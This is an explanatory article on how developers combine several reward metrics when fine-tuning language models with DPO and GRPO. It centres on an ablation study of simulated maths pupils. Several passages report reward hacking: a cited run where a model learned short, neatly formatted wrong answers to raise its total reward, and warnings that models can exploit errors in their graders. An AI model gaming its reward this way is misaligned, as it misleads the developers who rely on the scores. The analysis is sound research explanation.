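# Training language models on several reward metrics: one metric at a time, averages and side effects

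## How are several reward metrics turned into one training signal?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it on a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) until it responds in the way they want. They usually want several qualities at once. A news summary should be both complete and factual, and an answer to a customer should be correct, polite and short. But most fine-tuning methods accept only one signal per response, such as a score of 0.7 or a judgment that it is better than another response. Developers therefore have to combine their measurements of these qualities into one signal, usually by averaging them.

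For example, suppose a ten-year-old asks a model why ice floats on water, and the model produces four candidate responses. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy, clarity (how easily a child could follow it) and brevity. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long paragraph on hydrogen bonds and density | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
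| B: water spreads out as it freezes, so ice is light for its size | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: a cheerful comparison with a boat, half right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D: "Buoyancy, from trapped air" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

### Reward metrics and the reference model

A reward metric is a rule or model that scores a response on one quality, for use as a training signal. A word count is enough to measure brevity, but accuracy and clarity need something more elaborate, such as a model trained on human judgements or a second language model acting as a judge. The choice matters because training can exploit the flaws of any metric. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes rules as precise within their domain but brittle outside it. Learned reward models generalise better to new tasks, but under long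 training the language model drifts towards odd outputs that score well without being good. Judge models are flexible but can favour wordy answers and score inconsistently.

The four candidates come from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each one, token by token. SFT teaches format and style, but its data contain only responses to copy and none to avoid. Preference training and reinforcement learning later supply the contrast between better and worse responses. Both need a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. Training discourages drift from this copy because a model that drifts too far produces kinds of text on which its reward metrics are no longer reliable, and it may also collapse into a few stock answers that score well.

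### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Before DPO, the standard method was to fit a separate reward model to such pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to skip both steps.

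Their derivation starts from the goal that the older recipe already had: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus β times the model's divergence from the reference model. (The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The best possible model for that goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of reward/β, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of (new probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt,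 so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains probabilities and no reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − log( p(l) / p₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred response (the winner) and l the rejected one (the loser). p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability under the frozen reference model. Each log-ratio of p to p₀ is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The sigmoid function converts the scaled difference between the two log-ratios into a number between 0 and 1, the model's implied probability that w beats l. The negative logarithm makes the loss larger when that probability is low.

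At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both log-ratios are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket grows to 1.39, but with β at 0.1 the loss drops only to 0.63. The bracket has to reach 10 before the loss falls to 0.31, whereas with β at 1 it would only have to reach 1. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

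Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. DPO doesn't use the scores once the preferred response has been chosen, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 enters the loss in the same way as a pair scored 0.5 and 0.39.

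### From scores to preference pairs

In the original method people chose the winner. When metrics do the choosing, the procedure has four steps, which Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used to train a model to imitate pupils in online maths tutoring:

1. Sample several candidate responses to each prompt from the SFT model.
2. Score every candidate on every metric.
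3. Compare all candidates for the same prompt, two at a time, and make a preference pair wherever the scores differ by more than a threshold. The higher score wins.
4. Train the model on the pairs with the DPO loss.

The threshold is meant to remove noise. The loss ignores the size of the gap, so without a threshold, a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 would count as much as any other, even though its ranking may be due to chance. Scarlatos and colleagues sampled four candidates per prompt and set both the threshold and β to 0.1.

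Four candidates give six possible pairs. The training data below come from the ice example with the same threshold, scored once by accuracy alone and once by the averaged reward (the equally weighted mean of the three metrics).

| Candidates | Preferred on accuracy alone | Preferred on the average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | C |
| A and D | A | no pair |
| B and C | B | no pair |
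| B and D | B | B |
| C and D | C | C |

Ranking the responses by their average score instead of by accuracy reverses the preference in two of the six pairs. Response A, the paragraph on hydrogen bonds, wins all its comparisons on accuracy but none on the average. Two more pairs become ties, including A and D, the most and least accurate responses, so a model trained on the average learns nothing from comparing them.

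In every pair built from the accuracy column, the preferred response is also the longer one. A model trained on those pairs would learn to write longer responses, although nobody chose length as a goal, and its brevity score would fall. A change in one metric caused by training on another is called a side effect.

### Online reinforcement learning and GRPO

The four-step procedure is offline, meaning that the SFT model produces all the candidates before preference training begins. Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes, scoring the new responses and updating the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared the two approaches for a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers to maths problems. Early in training the two versions performed about equally, because the model still resembled its SFT starting point. Later the online version performed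 clearly better. This is only indirect evidence about DPO, but the same reasoning would apply, because the more a model changes, the less its old samples resemble what it now writes. Scarlatos and colleagues chose offline training to avoid the extra computation that continual sampling and scoring require.

Online methods turn each score into an advantage, the number that tells the algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage a response. A raw reward is a poor guide for this. A score of 0.6 is excellent on a prompt where the model usually gets 0.2, and disappointing where it usually gets 0.9. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, estimates the usual level with a second network, often about as large as the language model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt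 and uses their average as the yardstick:

advantage = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, within limits on how far one update can move the model. A separate penalty discourages drift from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods used, because the advantage compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per prompt.

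With the four ice answers as the group and accuracy as the reward, the advantages of A, B, C and D are +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. With the averaged reward, they are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Unlike DPO, GRPO keeps some information about the distances between scores. But as with DPO, switching to the averaged reward makes training discourage A, the response it would have encouraged most with accuracy as the reward.

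### Five places to combine metrics

Averaging the scores merges the metrics at the earliest possible moment. Both procedures offer later ones.

- The score. A weighted sum turns each response's metrics into one number before anything else happens, and equal weights make it an average. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the weighted sum, with non-negative weights that add up to one, as the typical approach to training on several objectives. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found the same habit in online work, where developers generally add up the rewards and hand the total to GRPO.
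- The pair label. The metrics can stay separate until the moment of deciding which response wins. A majority vote among the three metrics, for example, would rank A below all the other ice answers. A rule that demanded unanimity would produce no pairs at all, since the metrics disagree on every one of the six. *MAPES* (2026), itself a method for aligning a model with several values, lists earlier methods that build the separate scores into the preference data.
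- The loss. Each metric can have its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss, and training then minimises a weighted sum of the losses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use this as a baseline. Their own method trains on the pairs of one metric and brings in the others as a margin inside the DPO formula.
- The model's weights. Developers can train one model per metric and then average the networks themselves, number by number. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, showed that this works surprisingly well when all the models start from the same pre-trained one, and it lets a user pick the mixture after training. It can also go wrong: according to *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), merging models that each specialised in one objective often produces sharp trade-offs.
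- The advantage. In online training, the algorithm can compare each response with its group on one metric at a time and add up the results afterwards. Liu and colleagues propose this in place of adding the raw rewards.

### What an average settles, and what it can hide

Scalarization is any rule that turns several scores into one number, such as taking their weighted sum or the lowest score.

The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes in which no metric can improve without another getting worse. Which outcomes a model can achieve depends on how it is trained, so Rame and colleagues treat the true front as unknown and compare the fronts that different methods produce.

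All four ice answers lie on the front of their small example, since each beats every other on at least one metric. Choosing among them requires a judgement about what matters, and choosing a scalarization means making that judgement in advance. The plain average gives B and C the same score, 0.7, because a loss of 0.3 in accuracy is offset by gains of 0.1 in clarity and 0.2 in brevity. A teacher might well reject that trade, but the training signal no longer shows any difference between the two answers.

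Averaging adds almost no computation and works with any training method. Scarlatos and colleagues defend it because it can reach a point on the Pareto front if the front is convex, a condition that limits weighted sums in general. But the total can improve while an important metric gets worse. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that equal weights give the same total to a response with scores of 1, 0 and 0 and one with scores of 0, 1 and 0. In one of their GRPO runs on maths problems, with equal weights on correctness, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3 within five training steps, while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had settled on short, neatly formatted wrong answers. None of the three metrics was faulty,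 but the format and length rewards were easier to earn than the correctness reward.

A single-metric ablation is needed to judge whether the average is a good reward, since one bad run is not enough to reject it. One model is trained on each metric alone and another on the average, and every model is measured on every metric. If the model trained on the average comes close, on every metric, to the best that training on any single metric can achieve, a better rule for combining the metrics could improve little. If it falls well short on some metrics, the average is causing losses that the total score does not show.

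## What happens when a model is trained on one metric at a time?

Scarlatos and colleagues trained their simulated students on one metric at a time, using six of their seven metrics as rewards. Each model improved on the metric it was trained on, but only the model trained on correctness scored best on its own metric. That model also came last, or tied for last, on five of the other six metrics. Most of these differences are small, though, and some reflect only a handful of responses.

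### Predicting a pupil's next message

In a study published in July 2026, Scarlatos and colleagues used about 1,900 online chats between middle-school pupils in the United Kingdom and trained human tutors. In each chat, the pupil works on one multiple-choice maths question. The model receives the question and the conversation up to the tutor's latest message, then writes the pupil's next message, or turn. It scores higher the closer its message is to what the pupil actually wrote, so a good simulated student makes mistakes where the real one did. Developers want such models for training and testing AI tutors because trials with real pupils are slow and hard to run at scale.

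Seven metrics compare the simulated turn with the real one. All of them run from 0 to 1.

- Acts: 1 if both turns do the same kind of thing (answer a maths question, admit to not understanding, ask for information, acknowledge the tutor or go off topic), otherwise 0.
- Correctness: 1 if both turns answer the tutor's question correctly or both answer it wrongly, otherwise 0.
- Errors: 1 if the model makes the same mistake as the pupil, otherwise 0, counted only on turns where the pupil was wrong.
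- Knowledge: how similarly the two turns change another model's estimate of what the pupil has mastered.
- Cosine similarity: how close the two turns are in meaning, according to a model that turns text into lists of numbers.
- ROUGE-L: how many of the real turn's words appear in the simulated one in the same order.
- Tutor response: the average probability per token that a model of the tutor gives to the tutor's real next message when the simulated turn comes before it.

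Correctness measures agreement with the pupil, not whether the answer is right, so it is easy to misread. A model that always answered correctly would still score fairly well, because pupils' answers are right more often than wrong. When Scarlatos and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a pupil, it scored higher than their fine-tuned models on Correctness but lower on the other six metrics. They attributed this to GPT-4.1 mostly giving correct answers.

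Knowledge is the most elaborate of the seven metrics. A separate language model follows the dialogue and estimates the pupil's mastery of each skill that the question involves. The metric calculates how much each estimate changes after the real turn and after the simulated one. It sorts these changes into five equally filled bins, numbered 0 to 4, and measures the distance between the two turns' bins for each skill. In one dialogue, the pupil answered "c" and the model simulating the pupil answered "6/10". Both are correct, but a letter may be a lucky guess. The pupil's turn fell into bins 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1 for the six skills, and the simulated turn fell into bin 3 for all of them. The distances add up to 8 out of a possible 24, so the simulated turn scored 1 − 8/24, or 0.67.

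Another example from the paper illustrates all seven metrics. A pupil needs the missing number in 5/8 × ? = 1/6 and proposes to "do the inverse". The tutor asks what that would be, and the pupil replies "5/8 divided by 1/6?", which is the wrong way round. Different models wrote the next turn, and four of their turns scored as follows.

| Simulated turn | Acts | Correctness | Errors | Knowledge | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | Tutor response |
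|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5/8 divided by 1/6" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.182 |
| "5/8" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.182 |
| "8/5" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| A full solution, ending in 4/15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.153 |

The first turn repeats the pupil's words without the question mark. Five metrics rank it first or tied for first. Knowledge ranks the full solution above it, although the pupil had the problem backwards, and tutor response ranks "8/5" above it. One example can't show that these two metrics are unreliable, but both depend on a language model's predictions about a conversation, and those predictions can be weak. The model behind Knowledge has an AUC of 0.66 when it predicts whether a pupil will get the next question right. Given one pupil who will succeed and one who won't, it ranks them in the right order 66% of the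 time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that this looks low and point out that the model has to predict the answer without seeing the tutor's next question.

### The training runs

Every model in the ablation started from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Scarlatos and colleagues first trained it with SFT on the pupils' turns in 1,147 dialogues. On the full test set, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt matched the pupil's dialogue act on 50% of turns, and the SFT model matched it on 66%. DPO on the averaged reward added only one percentage point, so most of the gain over GPT-4.1 on this measure came from SFT.

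DPO used four candidates per turn, with the threshold and β both set to 0.1. The pairs came from a random fifth of the training dialogues, because a run on all of them had performed about the same. Scarlatos and colleagues left out the first five turns of each dialogue, where pupils are hardest to predict. The averaged reward produced 4,703 preference pairs. The model trained on them once in batches of 64, for roughly 73 weight updates.

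That is little training, and the DPO loss on held-out pairs fell only from 0.693 to 0.646. If every pair had shifted equally, this drop would mean that the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one had grown by a factor of about 2.6. A shift of that size often leaves the output unchanged, because at test time the models always write the most likely next token. In the fractions example, the 3B model wrote "8/5" both before and after DPO.

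Each single-metric run repeated the DPO stage with one metric as the reward. ROUGE-L counted towards the average, but no run used it alone. Scarlatos and colleagues tested the ablation models on a random 20% of the test data to save costs.

### Results by metric and by training run

Each column below is a model trained on the reward named at the top, and each row is a metric. The best score in each row is in bold.

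| Metric | None (SFT only) | Average | Acts | Correctness | Errors | Knowledge | Cosine similarity | Tutor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 0.6795 | **0.6962** | 0.6949 | 0.6692 | 0.6795 | 0.6846 | 0.6731 | 0.6897 |
| Correctness | 0.5546 | 0.5699 | 0.5677 | **0.5852** | 0.5524 | 0.5437 | 0.5371 | 0.5349 |
| Errors | 0.0506 | 0.0562 | 0.0506 | 0.0506 | 0.0562 | **0.0730** | **0.0730** | 0.0618 |
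| Knowledge | 0.8723 | 0.8691 | 0.8695 | 0.8652 | 0.8708 | 0.8756 | 0.8713 | **0.8763** |
| Cosine similarity | 0.7417 | 0.7433 | 0.7389 | 0.7275 | 0.7406 | **0.7486** | 0.7453 | 0.7447 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.3155 | **0.3181** | 0.3111 | 0.3129 | 0.3122 | 0.3147 | 0.2957 | 0.3137 |
| Tutor response | 0.2102 | 0.2104 | 0.2101 | 0.2081 | 0.2105 | **0.2124** | 0.2116 | 0.2113 |

To get the highest score on one metric, it was usually better to train on a different metric or on the average. The Knowledge run scored higher on cosine similarity than the run trained on it, and the same was true for tutor response. The tutor-response run narrowly beat the Knowledge run on Knowledge, and the averaged model narrowly beat the Acts run on Acts. Training on Errors hardly changed anything, probably because the SFT model so rarely made the pupil's mistake that there was little to learn from.

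Even so, each of the six single-metric runs did better than SFT on the metric it was trained on. If DPO had only changed the scores at random, all six would have improved about one time in 64. Training on a metric does seem to improve it, at least weakly.

Training on one metric also changed the scores on the others. Correctness training raised Correctness by 0.031, the largest gain in the table, but gave the lowest scores on Acts, Knowledge, cosine similarity and tutor response. Knowledge training had the best side effects, with the top scores on cosine similarity and tutor response and a tie for the top score on Errors, but it lowered Correctness from 0.5546 to 0.5437. Cosine-similarity training gave by far the lowest ROUGE-L score, 0.2957 against 0.3155 for SFT. This seems odd at first, because Scarlatos and colleagues use both metrics to measure linguistic similarity.

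Some of the side effects ran in both directions. Training on Knowledge, cosine similarity or tutor response lowered Correctness, and training on Correctness lowered all three. But training on Acts raised Correctness, while training on Correctness lowered Acts, so a gain in one direction doesn't guarantee a gain in the other.

ROUGE-L fell below the SFT level in all six single-metric runs, though mostly by tiny amounts. Only the averaged model, whose reward was the only one to include ROUGE-L, scored above the SFT level.

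### How well the average did

The averaged model has the best scores on Acts and ROUGE-L, and it beats SFT on every metric except Knowledge, where it drops from 0.8723 to 0.8691. Scarlatos and colleagues write that it "suffers on Knowledge, Errors, and Tutor Resp.", which is true compared with the best single-metric runs. Compared with SFT, it gained slightly on Errors and tutor response.

Another way to judge the averaged model is to compare its gains over SFT with the best gains from single-metric training. On Correctness, the best single-metric run gained 0.031 and the averaged model gained half of that. The averaged model got about a quarter of the best gain on Errors and on cosine similarity, a tenth on tutor response and none on Knowledge. This comparison is a little unfair to the averaged model, because picking the best of six runs for each metric favors lucky runs. The gaps still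 leave room for a better way of combining the metrics, though no one has shown that a single model could have all the best scores at once. Scarlatos and colleagues conclude that averaging is reasonable but that more advanced ways of combining metrics could do better overall.

The overall score gives less support to either view than one might expect. Scarlatos and colleagues don't compute a mean across the seven metrics, but it is easy to work out:

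| Reward used in DPO | Mean of the seven scores |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.4947 |
| Knowledge | 0.4932 |
| Acts | 0.4918 |
| Tutor response | 0.4903 |
| None (SFT only) | 0.4892 |
| Errors | 0.4889 |
| Correctness | 0.4884 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.4867 |

The averaged model scores highest, as expected, because it is the only one trained on something close to this measure. The match isn't exact, because Correctness and Errors apply to only some turns. The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by only 0.008. The model trained only on Knowledge, one of the seven metrics, scored 0.0015 below the averaged model. Three of the single-metric models scored below the SFT model, so training made them worse on this measure.

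### Differences of a few turns

Scarlatos and colleagues report one score per model and metric in the ablation, with no confidence intervals or repeated runs. They also do not give the number of turns in the test sample, but for the three yes-or-no metrics it can be inferred from the decimals. The Errors scores, for instance, are exactly 9, 10, 11 and 13 divided by 178, which implies 178 turns. The same reasoning gives 458 turns for Correctness and 780 for Acts. Multiplying each score by the number of turns for its metric gives the count of matching turns.

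| Reward used in DPO | Acts (of 780) | Correctness (of 458) | Errors (of 178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 530 | 254 | 9 |
| Average | 543 | 261 | 10 |
| Acts | 542 | 260 | 9 |
| Correctness | 522 | 268 | 9 |
| Errors | 530 | 253 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 534 | 249 | 13 |
| Cosine similarity | 525 | 246 | 13 |
| Tutor response | 538 | 245 | 11 |

The run trained on the average beat the run trained on Acts by a single turn on Acts. Training on Knowledge lowered Correctness by five turns. The top score on Errors is four turns better than SFT, and even if the models differed only on those four turns, all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. With two more matched errors, the Knowledge run would have beaten the averaged run on the mean of the seven scores.

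The gain of 14 turns from Correctness training is harder to dismiss. Its strength as evidence depends on how many turns the two models scored differently on, which the paper doesn't report. If they differed on 30 turns, the trained model did better on 22 and worse on 8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 60. If they differed on 100, the split was 57 to 43, and the chance is about one in five. A number near 30 is plausible after such light training, since many outputs probably didn't change at all. But this calculation treats turns from the same dialogue as independent, which they aren't, and leaves out random variation in training, such as which four candidates the SFT model happened to sample. The table also has 49 comparisons with SFT, so a few should look striking by chance.

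Scarlatos and colleagues also tested the 3B model with the averaged reward on the full test set, which has about five times as many turns, so those results are a partial check.

| Metric | Change from SFT, ablation sample | Change from SFT, full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | +0.0167 | +0.0117 |
| Correctness | +0.0153 | +0.0191 |
| Errors | +0.0056 | −0.0231 |
| Knowledge | −0.0032 | +0.0019 |
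| Cosine similarity | +0.0016 | +0.0014 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.0026 | +0.0051 |
| Tutor response | +0.0002 | +0.0004 |

On the full set, the averaged model still improves on Acts, Correctness and ROUGE-L. Knowledge, the only metric on which it fell below SFT in the ablation, now shows a small gain. Errors changes from a gain of one turn to a loss of about 21 turns out of 908. The 8B version of the model also gains on Knowledge and loses on Errors on the full set. The ablation is therefore not good evidence that averaging damages Knowledge, and the six single-metric runs had no larger test.

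*Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, gives another estimate of the noise. It compared SFT with the earlier study's DPO method on a new set of 1,775 maths tutoring dialogues, using an 8B model and five different splits of the pupils. DPO raised the mean Acts score from 0.586 to 0.593 and Correctness from 0.465 to 0.474, left cosine similarity at 0.680 and lowered ROUGE-L from 0.261 to 0.259. The standard deviations across the splits were between 0.018 and 0.034, larger than any of these changes. Some of that spread comes from easier and harder groups of pupils, which affect both models alike, so the standard deviations overstate the uncertainty about the difference between the models. Even so, they suggest that a ranking based on gaps of 0.01 or less in one split could easily change in another.

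### Unequal training data

Besides chance, the number of preference pairs could also affect the comparison. The six rewards probably produced different numbers of pairs, and a run with more pairs gets more updates and can move further from the SFT model. Scarlatos and colleagues give only one count for the 3B model, 4,703 pairs for the averaged run. They also mention only one threshold, 0.1, and don't say whether they changed it for single metrics.

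If the single-metric runs kept the threshold on score differences, it would have affected the metrics very differently. On a yes-or-no metric such as Acts, two candidates either tie or differ by a full point, so the threshold removes only ties. Tutor response scores are much closer together. In the fractions example, the turns from nine models, ranging from a fine-tuned 3B model to GPT-5 mini with reasoning, all scored between 0.153 and 0.189, so no two of them would have formed a pair. The tutor-response run did change the model noticeably, with eight more matches than SFT on Acts and nine fewer on Correctness, so it must have had some pairs to learn from. Either the gaps are wider on other turns or the threshold was lower.

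The runs may also have learned from different parts of the conversation, because the metrics don't all apply to the same turns. Acts applies to every turn, but Errors applies only where the pupil was wrong. Correctness has no score on turns where the tutor didn't ask a maths question, such as greetings and thanks.

This matters most for the Correctness run, which has the biggest gain on its own metric and the lowest scores on four others. Optimising Correctness may conflict with the other metrics, or that run may have had more pairs or a narrower kind of turn to train on, in which case any reward might have done similar damage. Repeating the ablation with an equal number of pairs per metric, taken from the same turns, would help separate these explanations.

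### Training and testing on the same metrics

Scarlatos and colleagues used the same metrics to pick the winners in training and to grade the finished models. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored Correctness both times. If it consistently misjudges some responses, training on Correctness can teach the simulated student to exploit those mistakes, and the test score will rise without the student becoming any more realistic. The researchers warn of this risk, which they call reward hacking, in which a model learns to "overfit to errors in the evaluations". They urge anyone who trains on such metrics to have experts check the results.

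A model's scores on the metric it was trained on are the most exposed to this problem. Side effects on other metrics are less exposed, because training doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting them. They are more exposed when the two metrics share part of their scoring process, as Correctness and Errors do by using the same GPT-5 mini prompt.

In a human evaluation by Scarlatos and colleagues, three people who had taught or tutored maths rated 190 turns from 38 dialogues. They compared the 8B model trained on the averaged reward with two versions of GPT-4.1, one given a plain prompt and one given a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same dialogue.

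| Model | Acts | Correctness | Errors | Linguistic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, DPO on the average | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The raters mostly agreed with the automated metrics. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for Acts, 0.69 for Correctness and 0.61 for Errors. The raters agreed with one another about as much on Correctness and Errors, but less on Acts (0.50), where one label covered most of the turns. Human and automated scores for linguistic similarity had a correlation of 0.74.

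This is decent evidence that four kinds of judgement are still meaningful after a model has trained on the average. It doesn't cover Knowledge and tutor response, two of the metrics on which the Knowledge run looked so good, because Scarlatos and colleagues considered them too subjective for people to rate reliably. The raters also saw no output from the single-metric models, where reward hacking is most likely because a trick that fools one metric raises the reward most when that metric is the whole reward.

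### What the models don't know about the pupil

All the models in the ablation share some weaknesses that no choice among these seven metrics seems likely to fix. Scarlatos and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models write too little (2.3 words per turn for the 8B model after DPO, against 4.1 for real pupils), rarely ask questions and sound much the same whoever the pupil is. Some real pupils write a lot, some give one-word answers and some sound helpless throughout. Every metric compares a single turn with a single reference, so none directly measures variety across pupils.

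Scarlatos and colleagues attribute the small gains from DPO to the difficulty of predicting what a pupil will do next. Duan and colleagues propose a more specific cause, that the models had no record of the pupil's earlier work. They gave their simulator a written profile of each pupil, based on recent answers and past dialogues, and trained both the simulator and the model that writes the profiles. They also left the linguistic metrics out of the simulator's reward because those can vary so much with context. Their method scored 0.644 on Acts, compared with 0.593 for the earlier DPO method on the same data. This gain of 0.051 is about three times the largest improvement over SFT on Acts from any reward in the ablation, although the two studies used different dialogues. Little of the gain came from preference training. In a test on one split, removing the simulator's DPO stage while keeping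 the profiles lowered Acts only from 0.605 to 0.602.

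## Why can training on a rarely earned reward fail?

DPO and GRPO both learn from differences between a model's responses to the same prompt. If the model almost never earns a reward, nearly all its responses score zero, so there are few differences to learn from.

This may be why training on Errors alone improved the simulated students so little. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the reward was too sparse because the SFT model, which wrote all the candidates, made the pupil's mistake only about 5% of the time.

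### How often the candidates differ

Suppose a metric scores every response 1 or 0, and each candidate has the same chance p of scoring 1, independently of the others. All n candidates score 1 with probability pⁿ, and all score 0 with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A preference pair needs at least one of each, so:

share of prompts that give a pair = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With four candidates, the share is 87.5% when p is 0.5 but only 18.5% when p is 0.05.

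| Chance of success per candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits, reached only if success is equally likely on every prompt. An average of 5% could mean a 50% chance on one prompt in ten and no chance on the rest. Four candidates would then give a pair on fewer than 9% of prompts. The average is also 5% if the model always succeeds on one prompt in twenty and always fails on the others, but then no prompt gives a pair.

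The difference can be large in practice. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8B model that began with 34% accuracy on a set of maths problems. If that accuracy were the same on every problem, even a group of only four responses would be all correct or all incorrect about 20% of the time. But the researchers had to skip roughly half of the problems in each batch for this reason.

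The Errors metric gives even fewer pairs because it applies only where the pupil was wrong, which was about 23% of the turns in the ablation's test sample. At a 5% success rate, at most 4% of all turns would give a pair. Acts applies to every turn, and the SFT model gets it right 68% of the time, so at most 78% of turns would give a pair.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the Errors run's training data. The part of the training data that DPO used contained between 1,500 and 2,100 pupil turns. That would give about 200 to 270 Errors pairs, enough for three to five weight updates, compared with about 73 in the averaged run. The estimate assumes that the sampled candidates matched the pupil's mistake as often as the SFT model did in testing, when it always wrote the most likely next token. The true rate could be higher or lower.

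Consistent with this, the Errors run seems to have barely trained. It matched the pupil's dialogue act on as many turns as the SFT model did, and matched on Correctness one time fewer. Every other single-metric run changed at least one of those counts by five or more.

### How much the Errors scores can show

The SFT model's Errors score in the ablation comes from just 9 matches in 178 turns. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.7% to 9.3%, which includes the Errors scores of all the other models.

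The test was therefore too small to show that training on Errors failed. A useful improvement, from 5% to 8%, would add about five matches and could easily have gone unnoticed.

The drop in Errors on the full test set is stronger evidence. DPO on the averaged reward reduced the 3B model's matches from 74 to 53 and the 8B model's from 60 to 48. Even if the 3B model had no matches in common before and after training, chance would produce a gap of 21 or more only about one time in 13, so the loss is probably real.

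Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that sparsity may also explain this loss, but that explanation is incomplete. A reward that gives no signal should leave a skill roughly unchanged. Since the skill got worse, something else must have pushed the model away from it, and the obvious candidates are the other six metrics in the average.

### A rare metric inside an average

A single Errors match still counts when averaged with the other six metrics. It raises the average by 1/7, or about 0.14, which is above the threshold of 0.1. If four candidates are otherwise equal and only one makes the pupil's mistake, that candidate wins a pair against each of the other three.

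At a 5% success rate, all four candidates miss the pupil's mistake on at least 81% of the turns where the metric applies. On those turns, Errors adds zero to every candidate's score, so the other metrics determine which one wins. DPO may then reward a different wrong answer because it shares more words with the pupil's. If many such pairs make the model less likely to produce the pupil's actual mistake, the Errors metric doesn't counteract that. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for a decline in performance, which sparsity alone cannot explain.

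GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so a metric on which all the responses score the same has no effect on the update. This problem can get worse during training. As the model moves towards rewards that are easier to earn, more groups contain no response that earns the hard reward, so that reward has less influence on the next update.

### Groups with zero advantage

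With a single yes/no reward, GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both successes and failures. If all the rewards are the same, the advantage's numerator and denominator are both zero. Shen and colleagues explain that software either adds a small constant to the denominator or skips the group. Either way, the reward has no effect on the update. In a mixed group, a rare success gets a lot of weight. One success in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

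When a group of responses gives no reward signal, DPO has no pair to train on and the prompt drops out of the loss, but in GRPO the penalty for drifting from the reference model can still affect the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined this on 190 maths problems that a 1.5B model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

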